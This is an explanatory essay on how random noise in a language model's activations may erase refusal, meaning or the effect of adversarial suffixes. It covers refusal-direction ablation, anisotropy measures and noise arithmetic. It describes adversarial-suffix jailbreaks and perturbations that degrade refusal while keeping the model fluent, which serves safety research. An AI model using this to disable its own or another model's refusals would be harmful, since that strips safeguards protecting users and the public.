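# How representation geometry decides what random perturbations destroy in language models

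## The three signals and the argument that noise erases one of them first

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. The model represents each piece as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and processes the text by doing arithmetic on these vectors. Adding enough random noise to the vectors turns the output to gibberish. Less noise may erase some information while leaving other information intact, and which information is lost matters for AI safety.

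Random noise added to a chat model's internal vectors can erase three signals: the one that makes the model refuse harmful requests, the one that carries the meaning of the text, and the effect of an *adversarial suffix*. An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that the model complies. The order in which they disappear matters because a little noise would work as a defence if it erased the suffix's effect first, but would leave a fluent model that no longer refuses anything if it erased refusal first. According to a popular argument, this order follows from how unevenly the vectors fill their space.

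### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining model internals to non-experts, gives an example in which the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, called the *token embedding*, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats this embedding as the starting state for the rest of the model's computation.

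The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{perceptron output}.$$

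In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the stream's vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, noise in the stream stays there until a later layer happens to cancel it. Attention can also carry the noise to other tokens, and once the noise changes an output token, that token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

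Before each part of a layer reads the stream, *layer normalisation* rescales the activation to a standard length. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the operation as removing the component along the vector whose coordinates are all 1, scaling what remains to length 1, and multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The model then applies a learned adjustment to each coordinate. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the removal step. In Llama-3-8B, $d = 4096$, so every activation has length 64 just before the learned adjustment.

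Because of normalisation, the absolute size of noise means little. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that raw activations grow longer with depth, steeply in some models. A more useful measure is the *relative noise level*, $c$, which is the length of the noise vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. A noise vector of length 10 is a large disturbance where activations have length 20 ($c = 0.5$) and a slight one where they have length 200 ($c = 0.05$).

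### A feature as a direction

A single coordinate of an activation need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model would behave the same if its whole residual stream were rotated and the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, unit vectors that may point anywhere in activation space. Their working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this to mean that the projection of an activation onto a concept's direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to the activation shifts behaviour accordingly. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

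In a toy model whose activations have two coordinates, the average activation is (2, 1) for harmless requests and (5, 5) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the harmfulness direction, (0.6, 0.8). A new activation is scored by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction and adding the results. An activation of (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The harmless average scores 2.0 and the harmful average 7.0, so with a cut-off halfway between them, at 4.5, this request counts as harmful.

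Adding the noise vector (−2, −1) moves the activation to (2, 4) and lowers the reading to 4.4, so the request counts as harmless. The noise vector (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but it leaves the reading at 6.4 because it is perpendicular to the direction. Only the part of the noise along the direction changes the reading. How much noise along the direction the reading can tolerate depends on the *separation*, the distance along the direction between the two averages, which here is 5.

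Subtracting one average from another, called *difference-in-means*, also works in full-sized models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted. They did this at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these candidates, they kept the vector that best disabled refusal when removed and best induced refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour. The *refusal direction* is that vector scaled to length one.

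### Refusal training, suffixes and random noise

A model trained only to predict text has no consistent tendency to decline requests. Developers train this in afterwards, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation, which both train a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The refusal signal is whatever difference in how the trained model represents harmful and harmless requests leads it to decline.

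Meaning is a much broader signal that includes what the text is about, who did what, and what the user wants. Experimenters mostly measure it indirectly, through perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text), test scores, or checks of whether answers stay on topic.

An adversarial suffix typically looks like nonsense to a human reader, unlike a *semantic jailbreak*, which is a fluent prompt that gets the model to comply through its wording or framing. The suffix and refusal signals may overlap, since Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes suppress the refusal direction.

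Unlike an attacker's perturbation, random noise has a direction that nobody chose. *Isotropic noise* has the same variance in every direction and is usually made by drawing each coordinate independently from one Gaussian distribution. Some experimenters draw *fresh noise* for every token or generation step, while others draw a *fixed random vector* once and add it unchanged to every token. They may add the noise to the token embeddings, to the activations at a middle layer, or to the model's weights.

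Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, also disturbs the vectors, but its rounding errors depend on the numbers being rounded and need not be isotropic. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) groups quantisation with parameter noise, activation noise and hardware faults as generic perturbations that may be enough to degrade safety behaviour. Experiments are needed to show whether results for one of these carry over to another.

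### Three senses of "erased"

Arditi and colleagues use "erase" to mean subtracting from every activation its component along the refusal direction, which leaves that component at zero. Noise instead leaves the old component in place and adds a random amount to it. When someone reports that noise erased a signal, they may mean any of three things, and experiments often don't separate them.

The signal may have become *unreadable*. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. If the probe does no better than chance on noisy activations, it can no longer detect the signal. Barez and colleagues warn that low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple. A probe fitted on clean activations may also miss a signal that one refitted on noisy activations could recover.

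The signal may instead have gone *unused*, meaning that the model's later computation no longer depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, in which a researcher projects the probe's direction out of the activations and checks whether the model's performance suffers. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged performance does not prove that the model does not use the information, since it may have a second copy elsewhere.

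The information a probe can decode from a model's activations can differ greatly from the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, split its activations into component features and deleted small sets of them. Deleting 16 features that ranked high both for a truth probe and for the model's output flipped 13% of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for the probe moved the probe's reading about five times as far but flipped only 6% of the answers. Deleting random features flipped 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips were not caused by a general breakdown. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in vision models that count objects, where some middle-layer activations influence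 the count although a probe can decode it only weakly from them.

Finally, the *behaviour* may have changed. Users notice this change, but movement inside the model does not always produce it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that rounding the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits lowered its projection onto the refusal direction by 0.80 when the reply had a forced start and by 1.42 when it had a free one. Behaviour did not shift with the free start, even though the projection fell further.

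Behaviour is also easy to misread. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that counts gibberish as a non-refusal. To account for this, they also used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times before answering, sorts answers produced under noise into four groups: refusals, on-topic answers without a refusal phrase, fluent answers that are off topic, and broken text. Only the on-topic answers can show that noise removed refusal but preserved meaning, and even some of those were echoed prompts or hedges. The safer measure is the *harmful compliance rate*, the share of plainly worded harmful requests that a model answers. The counterpart for attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack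 prompts that produce a harmful answer.

### The argument in premises

In its general form the argument runs:

1. Activation spaces are strongly *anisotropic*: activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others.
2. Isotropic noise is equally large in every direction, so it swamps low-variance directions first.
3. One of the three signals lies in low-variance directions.
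4. So that signal goes first.

The claim of anisotropy draws heavily on *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which found that the activations of three early language models lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of one of them, GPT-2, the vectors of two random words pointed in almost the same direction. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) found that in a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 of 4096 directions held 47% of the variance for toxic texts and 40% for safe ones, where an even spread would give 1.2%. A cone alone could come from one large average vector that all activations share, so it doesn't show how they spread around that average. The argument therefore needs measurements of variance by direction, taken from chat models at the layers where the three signals act.

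*Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) describes a familiar counterpart to Premise 2 in image processing. In natural photographs, power falls steeply from coarse structure to fine detail, while Gaussian noise has equal power at every scale, so rising noise obscures the fine detail first. The order depends on how the signal's power is distributed. In recordings of speech and music, power peaks around 300 to 400 hertz, so the same noise obscures frequencies in a different order, though still from weakest to strongest.

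For a language model, "swamps" needs a precise definition. Variance measures all the spread along a direction, whatever its cause, but telling harmful requests from harmless ones depends on the separation between the two groups. Supporting the premise requires measuring both variance and separation along the same direction, and showing that later layers are about equally sensitive to noise in any direction.

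Any of the three signals could fill the blank in premise 3. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, fill it with refusal. They quantised the vectors that a model stores for its attention parts and found that Mistral-7B, at 4 bits, lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose only 1.03-fold. Their explanation compares the energy (squared length) per dimension in a small set $S$ of safety directions with the average over the whole vector $h$:

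$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h\rVert^2 / |S|}{\lVert h\rVert^2 / d}$$

Here $\Pi_S h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the safety directions, and $|S|$ is the number of those directions. The signal-to-noise ratio within $S$ is $\alpha$ times the ratio for the whole vector. In a vector with 4096 coordinates and length 64, a typical component has size 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, a typical safety component has size 0.1, and the signal-to-noise ratio within $S$ is a hundred times lower than for the whole vector. Xu and colleagues say that refusal directions are few and that, *if* they also carry far less energy than average, an $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the loss.

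Such an arrangement is possible. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) stresses that, in data analysis generally, the information a decision needs can lie entirely in directions of negligible variance. But premise 3 depends on where the signals actually lie in a language model. To find out, someone would have to measure variance and separation along the refusal direction, the directions that carry meaning and the directions that a suffix shifts, all in the same model and at the same layer, with random directions for comparison.

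The conclusion needs its own test because the premises describe vectors at a single layer, and a model has dozens of layers. A direct experiment would add isotropic noise at one layer of one model, raise $c$ step by step, and record the harmful compliance rate, the attack success rate of suffixes, and the accuracy on ordinary questions at each step. It would also have to distinguish between the senses of "erased", since a probe might stop detecting the refusal signal at one value of $c$ while the model's answers change only at a much higher one.

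## Anisotropy: three ways a space can be uneven

Researchers use the word "anisotropy" for three different properties, which can overlap. All activations may share a large mean vector, their spread around that mean may be much wider in some directions than in others, or a few coordinates may hold values far larger than the rest. Premise 1 asserts only the second property, uneven variance, but much of the evidence quoted for it concerns the other two.

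### A shared mean vector

The most common measurement is mean cosine similarity. The cosine of the angle between two activations $h$ and $h'$ is

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers average this cosine over many random pairs of activations. The average is 0 if the vectors are scattered evenly in all directions and close to 1 if they lie in a narrow cone.

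A shared mean vector is enough to produce a cone. Suppose every activation has 4096 coordinates and length 64, and is the sum of a mean vector $\mu$, the same for all, and a remainder of its own. If $\mu$ holds 90% of the squared length, it has length 60.7 and the remainder has length 20.2. If the remainders of two unrelated activations are roughly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other, nearly all of the dot product comes from $\mu$, and the cosine is about 0.9. After subtracting $\mu$ from both, the cosine is near 0. If the remainders point evenly in all directions, it typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

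Subtracting the mean vector doesn't change the differences between activations, including the variance along each direction and the separation between harmful and harmless requests. A mean cosine of 0.9 is therefore not evidence for premise 1. The mean vector does affect how large the noise appears. At $c = 0.1$, the noise in this example has length 6.4, which is a tenth of the whole activation but almost a third of the part that distinguishes it from other activations.

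*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) pairs the cosine with a more direct measure, the mean-norm ratio. This is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors:

$$\text{MNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{mean of } h\rVert}{\text{mean of } \lVert h\rVert}$$

In the example, the ratio is 60.7/64, or 0.95. For a large sample of equally long vectors, the mean cosine is the square of this ratio.

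Mean cosine can mislead in either direction. If a space consists of two tight clusters of equal size that point in opposite directions, half of all pairs have a cosine near 1 and half near −1. The average is then near 0, although nearly all the variance lies along one line. In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) found a milder case in ELECTRA, an early text encoder whose activations formed dense but well-separated clusters and so had a low mean cosine.

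A few large coordinates can cause the opposite error. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies of the encoder BERT in which almost all vectors had large values in the same two coordinates. If two of 768 coordinates are always 20, and the others are random with a typical size of 1, then unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.51. Deleting the two coordinates brings the cosine to about 0.

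### An uneven spectrum

Premise 1 is about variance. To measure it, a researcher subtracts the mean from a sample of activations and computes their covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the *spectrum*. Two common summaries turn it into a number of directions in use:

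$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and effective rank both equal $k$. For other spectra, they can differ widely. In the spectrum from *Learning What to Forget*, the top 50 of 4,096 directions hold 47% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly within those 50 and within the other 4,046, the participation ratio would be about 223 and the effective rank about 1,020. Unevenness within either group would lower both.

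The two measures differ because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues and so depends mostly on the largest ones, while the effective rank gives more weight to the long tail of small ones. The popular argument puts one of the three signals in that tail, so a low participation ratio only weakly supports the argument. The variance shares are more informative. The top 50 directions average about 72 times the variance of the others, or 8.5 times the spread.

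A third summary, IsoScore, compares the variances along these directions with a perfectly even set and rescales the result so that 1 means the variance is spread evenly and 0 means it is concentrated in very few directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that IsoScore, unlike cosine similarity, does not change when the mean shifts.

A single abnormal token can wreck any measure based on the spectrum. Many models start every text with a special beginning-of-sequence token, and in the middle layers its activation may be hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, worked out the consequence. They stack the activations of one text into a matrix, without subtracting the mean. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$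 is the summed squared length of all the others, the share of the total that falls along the top direction is

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. Suppose that they don't line up at all ($\alpha = 0$), and that the first token is 100 times as long as each of 499 others. Then $M$ is 10,000 against an $R$ of 499, and one direction holds at least 95% of the total, even if the 499 ordinary tokens are perfectly isotropic among themselves. Subtracting the mean doesn't help much, because the first token remains far from everything else.

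Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested this by deleting what the first layer's perceptron adds to the beginning-of-sequence token in Llama-3-8B. The length of that token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' vector lengths, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Across models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the spectrum collapsed at the same depth where this token's vector grew.

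Older spectra may contain the same artefact. Bihani and Rayz found that the top ten directions held up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2, against 17–24% in BERT. Most of GPT-2's variance lay along a single direction, especially in layers 3 to 8. A few tokens with extremely large vectors would produce that pattern, so the 97% figure may not describe ordinary words.

### A few extreme coordinates

The unevenness of a single vector's coordinates can be measured by the share of its squared length that the $k$ largest hold:

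$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} h_i^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

If all 4096 coordinates were equally large, the top three would hold 0.07%.

BERT's two large coordinates appear in nearly every token, and subtracting the mean vector removes them to the extent that their values are constant. But *massive activations* affect only a few tokens, usually the first token and delimiters. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a hidden representation has typically fewer than ten such values, each a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

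*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce them. In Qwen3-8B, the perceptron in the seventh of 36 layers writes huge values into a few coordinates of a few tokens. The layers after it typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the values persist in the residual stream until the last two layers, where the perceptrons cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

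The same few coordinates always spike together, in nearly fixed ratios. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the perceptron's output in each of these coordinates is roughly proportional to $(s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised activation and $s$ is a direction that is nearly the same for all of them. A token whose activation lines up with $s$ therefore triggers all of them at once. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector becomes almost the same for every input once a layer has amplified it this way. That vector can then hold little information about the particular request. Sun and colleagues also suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text.

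The coordinate share also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of axes. The vector (64, 0, 0, …, 0) has all its squared length in one coordinate. Rotating the space can turn it into (1, 1, 1, …, 1), where each coordinate holds 0.02% of the squared length. The rotation preserves all lengths, angles and eigenvalues, and isotropic noise has the same distribution before and after. Extreme coordinates therefore matter for isotropic noise only through their effect on lengths and variances. Quantisation rounds each coordinate separately, so its effect does depend on the axes.

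The large values line up with coordinate axes, which is odd because a transformer would work almost equally well in a rotated space. Elhage and colleagues (2023), cited in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and attributed the alignment to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the updates for each dimension separately.

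### From BERT to current models

Ethayarajh measured mean cosine on 1,000 randomly sampled words per layer. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo, a recurrent model, also became more anisotropic with depth, though BERT's last layer was less anisotropic than the one before it. We can't tell from these figures whether the high cosines come from a large mean vector or a few large coordinates.

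Recent measurements of the mean cosine differ widely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports values above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model across five families, including Qwen3 and BLOOM. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports only about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 for Pythia, with little change from layer to layer.

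The figures come from different models and different sampling methods. The lower ones come from comparing the last tokens of different prompts, rather than random pairs of hidden states. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* notes that an earlier study found similarity rising with depth in Llama because it compared tokens from the same prompt, which influence one another. The refusal direction also comes from tokens at the end of the prompt, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to refusal. If the activations have similar lengths, a cosine of 0.2 means the shared mean accounts for about a fifth of their squared length.

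A space can also have an uneven spectrum with little sign of a cone. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined the updates that individual layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, over 4096 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer's updates clustered in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4096 dimensions. Yet updates by neighbouring layers to different tokens had a mean cosine of −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Cosines between isotropic vectors would have a standard deviation of 0.016 in 4096 dimensions and 0.033 in about 940.

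The unevenness also changes with depth. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and computed IsoScore for the last token of the prompt at every layer. Isotropy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later layers, and then dropped sharply, between layers 16 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B. Noise added at two adjacent layers could therefore act on quite different geometries.

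Premise 1 thus holds in a moderate form for the models measured this way. Variance is clearly uneven, but hundreds of directions carry an appreciable amount of it. The extreme figures, with nearly everything along one direction, come mostly from shared means or single abnormal tokens.

### Input embeddings

Token embeddings need separate treatment, because some experimenters add their noise there. Ethayarajh had already found that input layers were mostly less anisotropic than the hidden layers above them, and ELMo's input layer had a mean cosine near 0. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured the embedding tables of six newer models:

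| Model | Mean cosine between embeddings | Length of the mean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |

Five of the six have almost no cone. Within the Qwen3 family, the value is 0.02 for the embeddings of the 32-billion-parameter model, but more than 0.85 in the middle hidden layers of smaller models.

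*Kronecker Embeddings* ranks GPT-OSS-120B as by far the most anisotropic of the six because its mean embedding is so long. That ranking is doubtful because the length of the mean is informative only relative to the lengths of the embeddings. If all the embeddings in GPT-OSS were equally long, a mean of length 22 and a cosine of 0.05 would imply that each had a length of about 98, so the shared part would be small.

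These figures also weight every vocabulary entry equally, whereas ordinary text mostly uses a few thousand of them, and they describe only the mean, not the spectrum. They still show that a result about noise in embeddings can't be assumed to hold in a middle layer.

### Why activations come out uneven

The oldest explanation for the cone is that some tokens are much rarer than others. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A rare token is nearly always among the others, so training keeps pushing its embedding in the same direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, trace this explanation to two earlier studies. One of them found that subtracting the average vector made the representations almost perfectly isotropic.

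Godey and colleagues reasoned that if rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy, models that read and write single characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. But three such models, ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM, were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. So were many transformers that don't process text. For example, every layer of every speech model they tested had a mean cosine of 0.2 or more.

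Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause in attention, which compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Passing random inputs through a single untrained transformer block made them slightly more similar to one another. Adding a shared vector to the inputs made attention sharper, meaning it concentrated on fewer tokens. In training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and key drifted along a common line as attention sharpened. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift is a by-product.

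"Inherent" is too strong, though, because their own survey includes a vision transformer, MiT, that is close to isotropic, and another, ViT, with a low mean cosine in all layers. Anisotropy also occurs without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, which has no attention.

Reading direction doesn't explain the pattern either. Bihani and Rayz found more anisotropy in GPT-2 and XLNet than in encoders that read context on both sides. But *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's activations became more similar when it was allowed to attend in both directions.

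The input also affects anisotropy. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) kept the measured tokens fixed and shuffled the long text before them in increasingly large windows, which made the text harder for a standard compression program to compress. Mean cosine rose in transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, although the effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-70B. Because the measured tokens never changed, their frequency can't explain the rise.

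The work described so far concerns the cone. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to premise 1 because it deals with the directions in which activations vary. It starts by measuring how much each token's embedding moves between training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their own average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from that position. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were weaker, at −0.2 and 0.1.

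Bernas and colleagues then assume that, near any such position, the possible vectors lie on a gently curved surface. A small step of size $t$ along the surface ends only about $t^2$ away from the plane tangent to the starting point, so a step of 0.1 ends about 0.01 from the plane. The gradient for a weight matrix is proportional to its input, so the updates to weights for off-plane directions are about $t$ times as large as those for in-plane directions. The model comes to rely on the in-plane directions, later gradients favour them further, and variance concentrates there.

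To test this, they compared the gradient along the main directions of variation in the early activations of ten models with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the main directions received 21 times as much gradient energy per dimension as the perpendicular ones early in training, and 2.3 times as much late in training. Most of the other models showed a similar imbalance, often by a factor of ten or more.

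Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The gradient is proportional to the input, so it tends to be larger in directions where the input varies more, and the chosen directions were the ones with the most variation. The experiment is consistent with a self-reinforcing process but doesn't show that the process created the unevenness. Bernas and colleagues describe their derivation as local and limited to early training.

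### Even inside clusters

A space can be very uneven as a whole but nearly even in each neighbourhood. According to Ding and colleagues, a 2021 study by Cai and others found that transformer representations form separate clusters and are isotropic within them. AIRI's *shape of learning*, the research institute's summary of its own work, describes encoder activations as locally isotropic almost everywhere. It also reports that the number of dimensions in which the data vary locally rose early in training, then fell, and never exceeded about 60.

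An example shows how the two facts fit together. Take two round clusters in 100 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, and place their centres 20 apart. The overall variance is 101 along the line between the centres and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The participation ratio is below 4, although each cluster fills all 100 dimensions evenly. The direction with the most variance is also the one that separates the clusters, so a large eigenvalue may be a sign of a well-separated signal.

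Ding and colleagues tried three methods of removing anisotropy from models for language understanding, translation and summarisation. None gave consistent gains, which suggests that anisotropy is not merely wasted space. The most forceful method raised one isotropy score of a translation model from 0.88 to 1.00, but lowered its translation quality score by 3 points from 26 for English to Romanian, and by 6.5 points from 23 for German to English. The method may have disrupted training in other ways, since some of the language-understanding models trained with it gave the same answer to every question.

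Coskun and colleagues intervened on activations instead. At the layer where isotropy drops, the activations cluster by answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, on one set of questions, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the layer rose from 47% before the drop to 89% after it. Steeper drops were also associated with higher final accuracy. When they prevented the drop by making the activations more isotropic, the clusters did not form properly and the models answered fewer questions correctly.

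## What isotropic noise does to a single direction

Activation spaces contain many low-variance directions, so the popular argument now depends on premise 2, that isotropic noise swamps them first. We can calculate whether noise destroys what a model reads along one of these directions, at least when the model reads the feature by projecting onto that single direction.

### Noise length and noise along one direction

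Suppose a noise vector $n$ has $d$ coordinates, each drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Its squared length is the sum of $d$ squared coordinates that average $s^2$ each, so its length is about $s\sqrt{d}$. The length varies little between draws because large and small coordinates balance out. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, its standard deviation is about $0.7s$.

The projection of the noise on a unit direction $u$ is

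$$n \cdot u = \sum_i u_i n_i, \qquad \text{variance} = s^2 \sum_i u_i^2 = s^2.$$

Isotropic noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates shifts the reading along any fixed direction by about $s$, because the variances of the independent terms add and the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1. This shift is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the noise's length, and it does not depend on the variance of the activations along that direction.

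If $d = 4096$, an activation has length 100 and the relative noise level $c$ is 0.75, then the noise has length 75 and $s$ is 75/64, or about 1.17. This noise level is realistic, since Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors 0.75 times as long as its average activation.

Other papers report noise in units that need converting. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rescales each noise vector so that the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates match those of the activation. A vector's squared length is $d$ times the sum of its coordinates' variance and squared mean, so the noise is exactly as long as the activation, and $c = 1$. The paper nevertheless describes the resulting shifts as minor.

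*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the output of every attention part and every perceptron. In a model with 32 layers, each token would receive 64 separate draws. If no layer cancels any, the variances add, and the final standard deviation is eight times that of one draw. With $s = 0.1$ and 4096 dimensions, one draw has length 6.4 and the sum of all 64 has length about 51.

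### When a reading fails

Suppose the average readings for harmless and harmful requests are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and the readings in each class have a natural standard deviation $\sigma$. A cut-off halfway between the averages lies $\Delta/2$ from each. Independent noise raises the spread within each class from $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}$. If the readings and the noise are Gaussian, the share of requests on the wrong side of the cut-off is

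$$\text{error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With a separation of 10 and a natural spread of 2, the cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations from each average, and the error without noise is 0.6%. Noise three-quarters as long as the activation ($c = 0.75$) raises the spread to 2.32 and the error to 1.6%, which is about one extra mistake per hundred requests.

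Dividing both the separation and the natural spread by ten leaves the clean error at 0.6%. But the noise stays the same size, so the error at $c = 0.75$ rises to 34%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Relative noise level $c$ | $s$ | Error with $\Delta = 10$, $\sigma = 2$ | Error with $\Delta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.0% | 27% |
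| 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.6% | 34% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 2.4% | 38% |
| 2 | 3.13 | 8.9% | 44% |

We therefore learn little about how much noise a signal can survive from a probe's perfect accuracy on clean activations. For the signal to survive, the separation has to be large compared with $s$, and researchers can check this only if they report the separation in the same units as the activation's length.

### Variance and separation

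The weaker signal in the table also has a hundred times less variance, so premise 2 gets this pair right. Variance and separation are connected. If a share $p$ of the sample consists of harmful requests, the variance along the direction is

$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2.$$

In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the variance along a direction is at least $\Delta^2/4$, where $\Delta$ is the separation between the two group means along that direction. A direction with very little variance therefore cannot have a large separation, and even low levels of noise will obscure it.

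High variance, however, offers no protection. A direction with a separation of 10 and a natural spread of 0.5 has a variance of about 25 in a balanced sample, and one with a separation of 2 and a spread of 5 has a variance of 26. At $c = 0.75$, the error is 0.004% for the first direction and 42% for the second. The second direction's error is about 42% even without noise.

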